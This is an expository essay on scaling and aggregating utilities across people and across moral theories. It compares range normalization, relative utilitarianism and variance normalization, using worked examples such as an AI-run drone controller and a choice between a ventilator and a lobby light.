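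Pivato argues that people can make at least rough comparisons of welfare, since extreme cases are easy to judge. If Zara and her family are healthy, comfortable and safe, while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any account of welfare. Pivato adds that rough comparisons are enough for many public policy decisions, such as spending on disaster relief or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

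The other reason is that people compare minds whenever they plan their own lives. Someone who says that she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing two rather different personalities. So is someone deciding whether to have therapy or save for old age. If she can compare her own mind at different times, it would be odd if she could never compare her mind with anyone else's. A sceptic can object that memory connects her to her teenage self but not to a stranger. Pivato suggests that each person may be able to judge minds similar to her own, and that overlapping judgements, if consistent with one another, could form a chain that reaches people quite unlike her. Small errors could add up along such a chain, so it seems better suited to cases like Juan's than to deciding whether r is above or below 0.9s.

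It also matters who sets the range, because choosing a range narrow enough to give the city a full ranking amounts to choosing the weights. With a wide range, the controller has no instruction for tonight's flights. Pivato answers that some incompleteness may be unavoidable, which is fair, but the drones will still either fly or stay on the ground tonight.

Pivato's 2009 paper distinguishes two readings of the gaps. Either there is a true and complete ranking of everyone's well-being and we know only part of it, or the unclear cases have no answer. Coakley, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, treats the difficulty as limited knowledge, not impossibility. On the first reading, premise 3 is false as worded.

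The argument still works if we weaken the premise to "no fact that the parties can establish settles which unit is right". If residents and shop owners cannot find out whose gain is larger, reasonable people will disagree, and whoever sets the scale will settle the disagreement for them. Harsanyi could accept this for close cases and still hold that comparisons are about facts. Even the weaker premise fails in extreme cases. A scale on which four toys outweigh a child's life is wrong, and a city that rejected it would not be taking sides in a reasonable dispute.

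### Three claims about a scale

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three claims that someone defending a normalization may be making. The first is that it measures how people's utilities really compare. The second is that it is a fair way to count people, whatever the true comparison may be. The third is that it is only a convention, a common scale that lets people whose utilities can't be compared reach an equitable agreement.

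To see how these differ, suppose someone invented the test Robbins said was missing, everyone trusted it, and it showed that residents gain twice as much from quiet nights as shop owners gain from night deliveries. Range normalization sets the two gains equal, so it would be false as a report of how much each group gains.

Differences in how strongly people care don't undermine scaling preferences to give everyone equal influence as a fair way to count people. Elections already work this way. Some voters care ten times as much as others, and nobody thinks this shows a miscount. The standard example in favour of such a rule is the *utility monster*, a person whose preferences are so strong that a plain sum would give him whatever he wanted. One may accept that his preferences are that strong and still think it unfair to let him decide everything. To challenge the rule's fairness, a critic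 has to argue that equal influence is unfair, for instance because patients who need medicine at night deserve a larger share.

The test would not refute the convention either. If the three groups had agreed to range scaling because they needed some way to decide, the agreement would stand until they changed it. The relevant facts are whether they agreed and whether anyone pressured them. A city that never asked its residents can't defend range scaling as a convention they agreed to.

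Other kinds of evidence can still inform a judgement of fairness. For example, under mean-min scaling, adding D to the menu halves the value of a quiet night, which matters to anyone who wants each group to have equal influence. A finding like that shows whether a formula achieves a given aim, but not whether the aim is right.

Robbins's two grounds for treating people as equal match the second and third claims fairly well, since moral obligation is a reason of fairness and convenience is a reason for a convention. Daniel Hausman makes the first claim for range normalization, provided that utility means only preference satisfaction. *Statistical normalization methods* reports that its co-authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how moral theories really compare, though they think it clearly matters to the other two claims. The paper also discusses the objection that, while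 one can be unfair to a person, it is hard to see how one could be unfair to Kantianism. So a fairness argument for giving people equal influence may not carry over to the moral theories that a single person is unsure about.

Robbins pointed out that even if satisfactions were measurable and a policy increased their total, it would not follow that anyone ought to adopt the policy. That conclusion also requires the judgement that a larger total should win. In practice, though, people make the reverse mistake and treat a value judgement as a measurement. A city might adopt range scaling because it seems fair, and then announce that its drone rule "maximizes total welfare". The announcement is a claim about how much residents, shop owners and patients actually gain, and the fairness of the scale is no evidence for it.

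## Range normalization and relative utilitarianism

*Relative utilitarianism* adds up people's range-normalized utilities and picks the option with the highest total. Since the late 1990s, economists have published several proofs that it is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, or *axioms*, which differs from proof to proof. An engineer who set everyone's range to 1 would not be taking sides if even the people who lose had to accept the axioms. Whether they must depends on which axiom makes the ranges equal, and on whether someone who expects to lose could reasonably reject it.

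Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, write the rule in symbols. Let Φᵢ(x) be person i's score for option x on the 0-to-1 scale, measured with gambles as the strawberry's was. Society then prefers x to y exactly when

Φ₁(x) + … + Φₙ(x) > Φ₁(y) + … + Φₙ(y).

A person who is indifferent among all the options has no range to scale, so Peitler and Schlag score every option 0 for her. Relative utilitarianism resembles range voting, in which each voter gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins. Unlike range voting, it stretches everyone's scores over the whole scale.

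### Letting strength of preference count

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem assumes the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that society's ranking of two options may depend only on how each person ranks those two. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, uses an example to show that this axiom ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose Ann scores three options 1, 0 and α, and Bob scores them 0, 1 and α. If α is 0.99, the third option is a compromise that both like almost as much as their favourite. If α is 0.01, both find it almost as bad as their worst. Each person's order is the same in both cases, so under Arrow's axiom society's ranking must be the same too. Relative utilitarianism adds their scores, giving totals of 1, 1 and 2α, so the third option comes first if α is above 0.5 and last if it is below.

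Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's axioms, mainly by dropping the requirement that the social ranking ignore how strongly people feel. Their replacement covers only *redundant* options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good in everyone's view. If people change their minds about a redundant option and it stays redundant, society's ranking of the others must not change. In Brandl's example, the third option is redundant only when α is exactly 0.5, because then a coin toss between the other two matches it for both Ann and Bob. At any other value the weaker axiom doesn't apply, so society may rank a good compromise differently from a bad one.

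Under this rule, society can no longer compare two options by looking at those two alone. Adding an option that is someone's new best or worst can reverse the ranking of two old ones, as the noisier drones did. Karni and Weymark call this "arguably an unsatisfactory feature" of the rule. A majority with weak preferences could also lose out, since Arrow's axiom would have hidden how little it cared. But that is a poor reason to keep the axiom if the purpose of adding utilities is to let strength of preference count.

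### Equal treatment does not pick the scale

A rule that counts the strength of people's preferences needs a way to compare that strength between people. In *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon (1995) notes that her proof starts with no comparisons between people and ends with full comparability. All her axioms contribute to this, but if she had to single one out, it would be *anonymity*, the requirement that swapping preferences between people leaves the social ranking unchanged. A rule that satisfies anonymity can't use one scale for Ann and a different one for Bob.

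A loser would find anonymity very hard to reject. However, anonymity doesn't single out the 0-to-1 scale, because other scales satisfy it too. Sen raised this objection, using the example of the sum-to-1 scale, which is equivalent to mean-min normalization. Suppose the town's information service could also give a short summary of the medical facts. Ann thinks a summary is worse than a referral, while Bob thinks it is nearly as good as a referral.

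| | Full answers | Referral | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total, range scaling | 1.00 | **1.10** | 0.80 |
| Total, scores sum to 1 | **0.91** | 0.65 | 0.44 |

Referral wins on the first scale, and full answers win on the second. Both scales treat Ann and Bob symmetrically, because swapping their preferences would leave every total unchanged. Range scaling gives them the same distance from worst to best, while Sen's alternative gives them the same average. If Ann loses under range scaling, she can accept that everyone deserves equal treatment and still ask why that should mean equal ranges.

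### The axiom that does the work

A defender of range scaling can answer Sen with the axiom about redundant options. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, show how much that axiom contributes. They describe how a planner weighs two people, Ann and Bob, without using utility numbers. They ask how far the planner would lower Ann's chance of getting her best option instead of her worst in order to raise Bob's chance of getting his best instead of his worst by one percentage point. If the planner meets Harsanyi's conditions, the answer in percentage points is Bob's weight divided by Ann's, with both people's utilities scaled from 0 to 1. Under relative utilitarianism, the planner always trades one point for one point.

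Börgers and Choo reach that rate with three further axioms:

- *Separability*: the rate between Ann and Bob depends only on their own preferences. This rules out giving Ann extra weight because her preferences are unlike everyone else's, which a planner might want to do to protect a minority.
- *Invariance*: the rate does not change when someone changes her mind about a redundant option. This rules out giving Ann less weight because the planner thinks she has bad taste.
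- *Anonymity*: the planner treats everyone symmetrically.

Invariance excludes the rival scales. If Ann moves a redundant option from 0.2 to 0.7 on her scale, her average and variance change, so variance and mean-min normalization would change her weight. Range normalization would not change it, because her best and worst options stay where they were. Börgers and Choo turn any preference they consider into any other by moving one option at a time, always leaving one best and one worst option in place. Since Ann's weight can't change at any step, it must be the same whatever she prefers. Anonymity is then needed only to make her weight equal to Bob's.

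A loser such as Ann could reject invariance by arguing that the position of the middle options is evidence of how much she has at stake. But she would then have to accept that adding an exact copy of an option can change the result, since a copy is always redundant. An official could use copies against her as easily as for her, so I don't think her objection is strong.

Separability is easier to reject. Suppose one resident depends on night deliveries of medicine and everyone else wants quiet. She could reasonably argue that she should get more weight because she repeatedly loses alone. Harsanyi defended a similar axiom by arguing that social choices should depend only on the interests of the people they affect. The resident can accept that principle and still want her isolation to count, because she is one of the people affected.

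The proof applies only when no two people have identical preferences and there are more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo find the second condition reasonable, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than American citizens, but an AI system choosing among four flight rules has far too few options to meet it. They also found errors in the proof Dhillon published in 1998, and do not know whether anyone can repair it. Most importantly, they describe their approach as an account of what a planner's choices reveal, and say that the moral plausibility of the axioms is irrelevant to it. The approach can therefore show someone who loses under such a planner how the planner weighs people, but it gives them no reason to accept that weighting.

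### Equal strength by definition

Karni and Weymark offer a moral argument. They take Harsanyi's conditions, which already give a weighted sum, and add an axiom they call *impartiality*. Under this axiom, if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two options, and everyone else is indifferent, society must be indifferent too.

Suppose Ann gains 0.3 from a change and Bob loses 0.3, both on the 0-to-1 scale. Impartiality says that the change makes society neither better nor worse off, so

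w_Ann × 0.3 = w_Bob × 0.3,

and the weights are equal. The general proof is the same, with one extra step to show that every pair of people has some such conflict, possibly between lotteries.

Impartiality between equally strong preferences would be strange to reject, but the argument depends on what "equally strong" means. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a person's preference by the equivalent increase, in her view, in her chance of getting her best option rather than her worst. Going from worst to best therefore has a strength of exactly 1 for everyone, so the definition makes the ranges equal before the impartiality axiom is applied. If they had measured strength in standard deviations, the same proof would have produced variance normalization.

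They call their measure a normative judgement and say that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They give three reasons for it, which they admit are contentious: differences in probability are a natural measure of strength, the measure makes expected utilities easy to calculate, and two equally strong claims stay equal if we dilute both in the same way with a lottery. The last two reasons apply just as well to variance-scaled utilities, because any rescaling that changes only the zero and the unit preserves both properties. Someone who loses out under this measure can therefore accept impartiality and still reject the measure.

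Peitler and Schlag's proof uses a menu on which each option is best for one person and worst for everyone else. Their axioms require society to be indifferent among these options, so they assume that giving Ann everything she wants is exactly as good as giving Bob everything he wants. Each option's total is one person's weight, so all the weights must be equal. The economist Uzi Segal, who derived relative utilitarianism for problems of dividing resources, stated a similar assumption in the title of his 2000 paper, "Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad". Someone who would die under one of those dictatorships but only be bored under another might well reject this assumption.

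### If welfare is getting what you want

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman reached the same scale without appealing to fairness. He starts from the view that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer, regardless of how they feel about it. If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. They are also equally well off if both are at the top, because neither has any preference left to satisfy. Anyone who thinks that Jill's worst is lower than Ira's must be counting something besides preference satisfaction, such as pain.

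Hausman also asks us to suppose that Jill's preferences became identical to Ira's without affecting how well off she is in herself. If the bottom of her old preference scale had been lower than Ira's, her welfare would have changed, which contradicts the supposition.

So two people's least preferred options get the same score, as do their most preferred options, and their choices between gambles fix the scores in between. Hausman calls this the *zero-one rule* and holds that it is the only correct way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied. It requires every scale to have a top and a bottom. If Jill's preferences had no upper limit, she would always be infinitely far from complete satisfaction, and so would anyone else whose preferences had no upper limit. The scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the options currently available.

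Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, restates the argument and tests it with two men who each have what they most prefer. One is happy and the other, John, is depressed. The zero-one rule must count them as equally well off, even if we could read their minds, because it treats John's depression as irrelevant, not merely hard to observe. Hausman could accept this example, since he does not recommend the rule. He thinks that the preference view of welfare leads to the rule, and that we should give up the view because the rule's results are unacceptable.

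In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 1996 reply with the same main title, Weintraub holds that Hausman fails to show that the rule is the only one. There are several rival rules. Gonczarowski and Segev mention a proposal to give everyone the same marginal utility at a poverty line. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) studies a rule for dividing goods under which each person's values must sum to the same constant, so nobody can overstate one good without understating another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, so one person's scores could run only from 0.50 to 0.51. Caradonna and Raines prove that, among sufficiently varied people who maximize expected utility, relative utilitarianism is one of three basic ways to add utilities in a common unit.

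Listing rival formulas doesn't refute Hausman, though. Under variance scaling, Jill's best option can score higher than Ira's, and Hausman could ask what the extra score measures if both already have everything they want. A better reply is that equal satisfaction doesn't imply equal amounts, just as two full glasses can hold different amounts of water. Hausman's argument shows that Ira and Jill are equally satisfied at their best options and equally unsatisfied at their worst. But a sum of gains depends on how much each person gains, and someone who thinks that Jill simply cares more about everything will say that she gains more in moving from her worst option to her best. The preference view, as Hausman reads it, doesn't allow for that difference. Anyone who believes that the difference matters should agree with him that the view is wrong, and has no reason to use the zero-one rule.

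### A lobby light and a ventilator

An invented case tests the rule. During a power cut, an AI system decides whether a block of flats uses its last battery to light the lobby or to run a ventilator in Nadia's flat. Nadia will die without the ventilator. Owen, who knows nothing about her, slightly prefers a lit lobby. Nobody else is in the building.

Range normalization over these two options scores the lit lobby 1 for Owen and the ventilator 1 for Nadia, so the options tie. By Karni and Weymark's measure the two preferences are equally strong, and impartiality requires society to be indifferent. If a neighbour who shares Owen's taste comes home, the lobby wins by 2 to 1. If Owen had not cared about the lobby, he would have had no weight, but even the faintest preference for it gives him as much weight as Nadia.

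This is plainly wrong as a measure of welfare. The obvious fix is to use Hausman's wider scale, which also has the same effect as the extra options in the case of the toys and the dying child. Suppose death is the worst thing either of them can imagine, and Owen would not accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to have the lobby lit. The light is then worth less than a millionth of his scale. If Nadia puts life on a ventilator halfway between death and the best life she can imagine, the ventilator is worth 0.5 to her, and it would take more than 500,000 people like Owen to outweigh her.

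The repair works because Owen's tastes are mild only about lobbies. But, as Hausman points out, it creates a different problem by scoring people as better off if they are good at imagining misery. Suppose Owen now needs a ventilator too, and his situation is exactly like Nadia's except that he can imagine torments far worse than death, the worst of which is nine times as far below death as the best life is above it. On his scale the worst torment scores 0, death 0.90, life on a ventilator 0.95 and the best life 1. The ventilator is worth 0.05 to him and 0.5 to Nadia, so she gets the battery because his imagination is more vivid.

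Widening the set of options doesn't help if someone has mild preferences about everything. Owen might not care very much about anything, including his own life. He could still make the same choices between gambles as Nadia, and the 0-to-1 scale would then stretch his small stakes to match her large ones. A commenter below an online summary of Hausman's paper objects that a bacterium going from its worst state to its best would count for as much as a human doing the same. Another replies that this follows only if bacteria have preferences in a morally relevant sense. That resolves the case of bacteria but not Owen's, because his preferences certainly count.

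Stretching a small stake is sometimes justified, however. Peitler and Schlag describe a monopolist that sells to students and adults. It would charge students $20 and adults $35 if the law allowed, and everyone $30 if it had to set a single price. Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. A single price costs the students $7,500 of surplus and gains the adults $18,750, so it is better by that measure. Relative utilitarianism instead scales each group's utility from 0 to 1 over all the prices the firm might charge, from its costs upwards. Under a single price, the students then fall from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the adults rise from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, the students' loss outweighs the adults' gain, so relative utilitarianism favours separate prices. The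 students' stake may look small in dollars only because they have little money, and in that case equal ranges correct a bias. But the formula would stretch their stake by the same amount if they just didn't care much for the product.

### Counting votes

Suppose instead that the rule is a way to share power. Dhillon describes her result as extending a theorem by Kenneth May, which singles out majority rule as the fair way to choose between two options, to choices among more than two. The purpose of the rule is then to give mild and strong preferences the same range, as in an election, so that nobody can gain power by claiming to feel more than others or lose it by being easily contented.

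This reading also changes what a loser can reasonably complain about. If the residents of the block vote on the colour of the lobby and Nadia loses, she can't complain that she cared more, because she had the same vote as everyone else and may win next time. If they vote on her ventilator, she can object that no majority should have the power to decide such a thing, however fairly it counts the votes. Democracies therefore put some matters, such as basic rights, beyond the reach of an ordinary majority.

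An AI system that used relative utilitarianism in this way would need a similar list. It might first reserve power for medical equipment, then add up the residents' 0-to-1 scores to divide the rest among the lobby, the lifts and the heating. Relative utilitarianism cannot supply the list, because its scale does not distinguish the ventilator from the lobby light.

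## Variance normalization and the idea of equal say

Relative utilitarianism shares out power by giving everyone the same range. Its main rival, variance normalization, owes much of its defence to philosophers who were working on a problem with only one person in it. *Moral uncertainty* is the situation of a decision-maker who gives some credence, or degree of belief, to several moral theories that disagree. One proposal is to treat this like uncertainty about the weather. If T₁(x) is the score of option x on the first theory and c₁ is her credence in that theory, she should pick the option with the highest

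c₁T₁(x) + c₂T₂(x) + … + cₙTₙ(x).

This is Harsanyi's weighted sum with credences as the weights, and it has the same gap. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average well-being, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. A policy that halved average well-being and quadrupled the population would double the total, so it would be worse under the first theory and better under the second. Neither theory includes a rate for converting its units into the other's.

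*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, shows how much depends on the exchange rate between two theories' units. Suppose we match the units of total and average utilitarianism in a world with one inhabitant. In the real world, giving everyone one more unit of well-being then counts as billions on the total theory and as 1 on the average theory, so total utilitarianism will determine almost every choice about population, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If we match the units in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, average utilitarianism will determine almost every choice.

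### Lockhart's principle and the charge of arbitrariness

In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the *Principle of Equity among Moral Theories*. In any situation, it gives each theory's best available action the same maximum score and each theory's worst the same minimum score. This is range normalization, applied to theories and recalculated for each decision.

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, called Lockhart's principle arbitrary because Lockhart could just as well have equalized the distance from the average option to the best one. Sepielli also objected that the principle makes the ranking of two actions depend on what else is available, that it can assign inconsistent values from one situation to the next, and that it can lead someone to a course of action worse than another they could have taken. Sepielli (2006), in *Review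 of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, had already objected that the principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake. A small lie may hardly matter to a utilitarian and matter a great deal to a Kantian, but the principle gives the two theories the same stake in it.

Sen had made the same charge of arbitrariness about people's utilities decades earlier. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord answer both charges by proposing a standard for judging the formulas. Their *principle of equal say* is that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence over what the decision-maker does. They admit that this is vague, but they hope a precise version will single out one formula.

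### Sophie and the murderer at the door

They first use the principle against range normalization. Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family only by lying.

Range normalization over everything Sophie might ever do makes the two theories' scales equally long. The absolutist theory sorts nearly all options into two classes, permissible and forbidden, so one lie spans its whole scale. On the utilitarian theory, the lives of a family of four span only about four parts in twenty billion of the scale. Even after we multiply by her credences, the case against lying is about 50 million times as strong as the case for it. Under this method, she should tell the murderer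 the truth even if her credence in the absolutist theory were one in a hundred million.

This is a strong objection to that form of range normalization, but it does not apply to Lockhart's version. If Sophie rescales for this decision alone, lying scores 0.99 and telling the truth scores 0.01. Her 1 per cent credence determines her choice only when the scale has to cover every decision she could face.

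### Distance from indifference

A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice, no matter how much credence the decision-maker gives it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore propose measuring a theory's say by how far its scores are from all being equal.

With two options, we can draw this on graph paper. A theory that scores option A at 4 and option B at 1 is the point (4, 1). Indifferent theories lie on the diagonal, where both scores are equal, and the closest is (2.5, 2.5), at a distance of √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.12. A theory at (3, 4) is only 0.71 from the diagonal, so we triple its scores to give it an equal say.

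With more options, the closest indifferent theory gives every option the first theory's mean score. The distance to it is the square root of the sum of squared differences from that mean, which equals the standard deviation times √n, where n is the number of options. The paper leaves out the √n, which makes no difference here because it is the same for every theory. Making the distances equal therefore makes the standard deviations equal, which is variance normalization.

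The argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the sum of the differences on each option (taxicab distance), equalizing it equalizes the *mean absolute deviation*, the average distance of the scores from their median. If distance is the largest single difference, equalizing it gives range normalization. The choice of measure changes the winner in the drone example. A wins under the largest difference, B under straight-line distance, and C under taxicab distance, where C scores 1.00, B 0.95 and A 0.60. Each of the three groups could therefore defend the formula that favours it as the one that gives everybody an equal distance from indifference.

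Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is "not obviously correct for this space". They defend it as the only distance in the family that treats all directions alike, but allow that readers with different mathematical tastes might prefer another. Treating all directions alike matters in physical space because no direction there is special. Here the axes are options such as "daytime flights only", and a direction between two axes is a blend of scores for different options. It is hard to see why a fair method should treat the blend exactly like an option. The argument excludes mean-min scaling and Sepielli's alternative, since no distance in the family leads to either, but it doesn't select variance normalization from the remaining methods.

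### What a little more credence is worth

Their other argument uses the idea of *voting power* in elections, which is the chance that a voter decides the result if every way the others might vote is equally likely. For theories, the equivalent of one more vote is a tiny increase in credence. If we know nothing about the decision-maker's other beliefs, the chance that this increase tips the choice from B to A is proportional to the gap between the values the theory gives A and B. To give every theory the same chance of tipping a choice, we must equalize the average gap between pairs of options across theories. Statisticians call this average the *mean absolute difference*.

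But tipping a choice matters more when more is at stake. By utilitarian standards, tipping a choice about a million deaths achieves far more than tipping one about a pinprick. So Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiply the chance of tipping each choice by the gain from tipping it. Both are proportional to the gap between the values a theory assigns to the two options, so their product is proportional to the gap squared. Averaged over all pairs of options, the squared gap is twice the variance, so theories must have equal variance to have equal expected gain.

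| What "equal say" equalizes | Resulting scale | Winner among the drone rules |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference from indifference | Range | A |
| Straight-line distance from indifference | Variance | B |
| Taxi distance from indifference | Mean absolute deviation | C |
| Chance of tipping a choice | Mean absolute difference | C |
| Chance of tipping a choice × gain from it | Variance | B |

Variance is the only scale that both arguments can support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the most natural assumptions in each argument lead to it. The voting argument seems better because it explains why the gaps should be squared, whereas the distance argument squares them only because the formula for Euclidean distance does.

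It has a weakness of its own, however. Saying that two theories gain equally from a little extra credence requires a common unit of gain, which is what normalization is supposed to provide. The paper measures the gains in the units that variance normalization itself produces, so the fairness test already assumes those units. The test isn't empty, since range scaling fails it when gains are measured in range-scaled units. But passing it shows only that variance scaling is consistent with itself, not that a unit of gain on one theory really matters as much as a unit on another.

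### One decision or all of them

Variance scaling can be narrow, done separately for each menu, or broad, done across all the decisions one might face. Narrow scaling can rank options in a cycle, as it did when a city compared three rules two at a time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object even more strongly that it gives every theory the same stake in every decision, a complaint Sepielli made in 2006. Their broad version averages each theory's variance across every menu the decision-maker might face, giving likelier menus more weight, and scales the theories so that these averages are equal.

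Variance is hard to define over all conceivable options. On many moral views, an option's value depends on what else one could have done, so it has no single score. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, adds that total utilitarianism has no best possible option, because for any happy world there is a happier one. Its range over all possible options is infinite, and its variance is undefined. Giving very good and very bad options low enough probabilities can make the variance finite, so this approach needs a *measure*, a rule that assigns a probability to each option or menu.

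The choice of measure of spread can decide the result. In Sophie's case, suppose that half the options she might face involve something the absolutist theory forbids. Ordinary options are worth two lives more or two lives less than the average, equally often, and a tiny fraction of options are worth ten billion lives more or less. If that fraction is one in a trillion, the rare options contribute 10⁻¹² × (10¹⁰)² = 100 million to the variance on the utilitarian theory. The standard deviation is then about 10,000 lives, so her family's four lives carry almost no weight and Sophie should not lie under variance scaling, just as under range scaling. If the fraction is one in 10²⁰, the standard deviation is about 2.2 lives and she should lie. So variance scaling gives the sensible answer only if catastrophes are rare enough, and nobody could estimate such probabilities with any confidence. Mean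 absolute deviation does better here because it does not square the rare extremes, so she should lie in both cases.

If her current probabilities set the scale, it would shift as she learns and acts. She could then face a choice where she should take A, even though she knows that taking it would shift the scale and leave her wishing she had taken B. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore use her *fundamental prior*, the probabilities she would assign before any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she ought to do today depends on that prior. He also cites Pivato's complaint that the measure is an unexplained addition that the theory needs to work.

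The measure was meant to keep the result from depending on how finely we describe the options. If we split one option into two more specific versions and divide its probability between them, the variance stays the same. Gustafsson points out that this doesn't help when a real duplicate is added to the menu, because the option and its duplicate together have a higher prior probability than the option had alone.

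*Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a related problem with irrelevant details, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Suppose the drone controller has one rule for clear nights and another for stormy nights, which are equally common, and patients care only about the stormy ones. A programmer then lets it have separate rules for storms that the forecaster records in blue ink and storms recorded in black. Nobody cares about the ink, but a policy picked at random may now be good for patients in blue-ink storms and bad for them in black-ink storms, and these effects partly cancel out. The variance of the patients' scores halves, so variance scaling makes their preferences count for 41 per cent more. The range stays the same, because the best policy for patients is still the one with the best rule for every storm. The paper describes this sensitivity to irrelevant details as a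 big worry, since an engineer could no longer leave irrelevant variables out of the model.

### When it pays to misreport

People have reason to lie about their scores, a problem that doesn't arise when the scores come from moral theories. A good scale might be one that rewards honest reporting, and variance normalization has an advantage here under one assumption.

Suppose a voter's true scores for four options are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and she has no idea how anyone else will vote. Under the voting argument, her chance of tipping the choice between two options is proportional to the gap she reports between them. If she does tip it, she gains the true gap. So her expected benefit is proportional to the true gap times the reported gap, summed over all pairs of options.

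| Scale | Her best report | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 20% |
| Variance | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | none |
| Mean-min | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 80% |

Range scaling fixes only a voter's highest and lowest scores, so she exaggerates everything in between. If everyone does this, the method turns into approval voting, in which each voter accepts or rejects each option. Under mean-min scaling, she does best by pretending to care only about her favourite. Under variance scaling, exaggerating the gap between two options raises the variance, so rescaling shrinks all her other gaps. She therefore does best by reporting gaps in proportion to what she really cares about.

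The assumption is that all voters have the same beliefs about which options are likely to be in contention, and that the variance is calculated using those beliefs. In an actual election, people know a good deal about their opponents and can sometimes use that knowledge to gain by misreporting their preferences. In the drone example, the city uses variance scaling and B wins with 2.42 to A's 2.24. Residents like A and D equally, but they know that D can't win. If they claim to find D as bad as B and C, their standard deviation drops from 0.5 to 0.433, and A wins with 2.55 because their support for A counts for more when none of their influence goes to D. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that every non-dictatorial way of normalizing and adding utilities sometimes rewards lying if it respects unanimous preferences.

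### A plan that every theory rates worse

Gustafsson's main objection concerns decisions over time. Suppose someone has 50 per cent credence in each of two theories. A new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but she doesn't yet know which. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 60 per cent. She will then choose between a bold option, which scores 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other, and a compromise, which scores 4 on both.

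With only two options, range and variance scaling within the decision both preserve only the order of the options, so she will follow whichever theory has 60 per cent and take the bold option. If the first theory is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the paper supports it, so on that theory her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for the compromise. The same calculation holds for the second theory. Before she reads the paper, she can therefore tell, without comparing values between the theories, that her method commits her to a plan that both rate as worse than the compromise.

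She could avoid this by scaling over all the plans open to her at the start, which would make the compromise win. But her choice after reading the paper would then depend on options she would have had only if the paper had supported the other theory, and Gustafsson thinks a conscientious person should ignore options that are no longer possible. He argues that any method that avoids comparing theories' units must either lead to the worse plan or depend on those lost options.

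Broad scaling avoids the problem if the two theories vary equally across the wider set of decisions. The scores of 5, 4 and 1 then keep their relative sizes, and the compromise beats the bold option by 4 to 3.4. The example is therefore a good reason not to use narrow scaling, but the argument against broad scaling depends on the separate objections to the measure.

Groups of people can fall into this trap too, and it harms them more. Suppose two neighbourhoods of about the same size share a drone controller. Each decision affects slightly more people in one neighbourhood than in the other, and each is equally likely to have the larger group. Narrow scaling gives the larger group 5 and the smaller 1, when a compromise would give both 4. Over time each neighbourhood averages 3, so both would be better off with a method that took into account that the winner gains only 1 over the compromise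 while the loser gives up 3. Each neighbourhood can work this out from its own numbers alone.

### Which arguments apply to people

The abstract of *Statistical normalization methods* recommends variance scaling for individuals as well as for theories, but the article concentrates on theories. The mathematics and the free choices of distance and measure are the same in both cases, but the reasons for wanting equal say are different.

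A theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, so a critic can say that if a theory scores the options in a decision as nearly equal, we should represent it that way rather than inflate its scores to give it equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that equal say can still guard against *fanaticism*, in which a theory that is almost certainly false determines the decision because the stakes are enormous if it is true. In their example, a theory forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Suppose someone gives this theory a credence of 0.0001 per cent and is otherwise sure of utilitarianism. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

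For people, fairness is a better argument for equal say than preventing fanaticism. A theory with low credence is probably wrong, but a small group of patients who need medicine at night isn't probably wrong about needing it, so its size is no reason to suspect that it has exaggerated its stakes. Equal say would shrink a real emergency as readily as a fanatical theory's claim. When an AI system has to choose between Nadia's ventilator and Owen's lobby light, scaling their preferences over those two options gives a tie, whether by variance or by range.

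Variance scaling also gives more weight to a group that wants only one option from a long menu. Suppose a city compares a hundred rules, and one group wants a single rule and dislikes the other 99 equally. Its standard deviation on the 0-to-1 scale is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1. A group that accepts half the rules has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the first group gets five times as much weight on the one rule it wants. The defence is that this group has no say over the other rules, so it can concentrate its influence where it cares. That seems right if the rule allows urgent medical flights. It seems less right if the group wants the drones painted green, but variance scaling gives the group the same weight in both cases.

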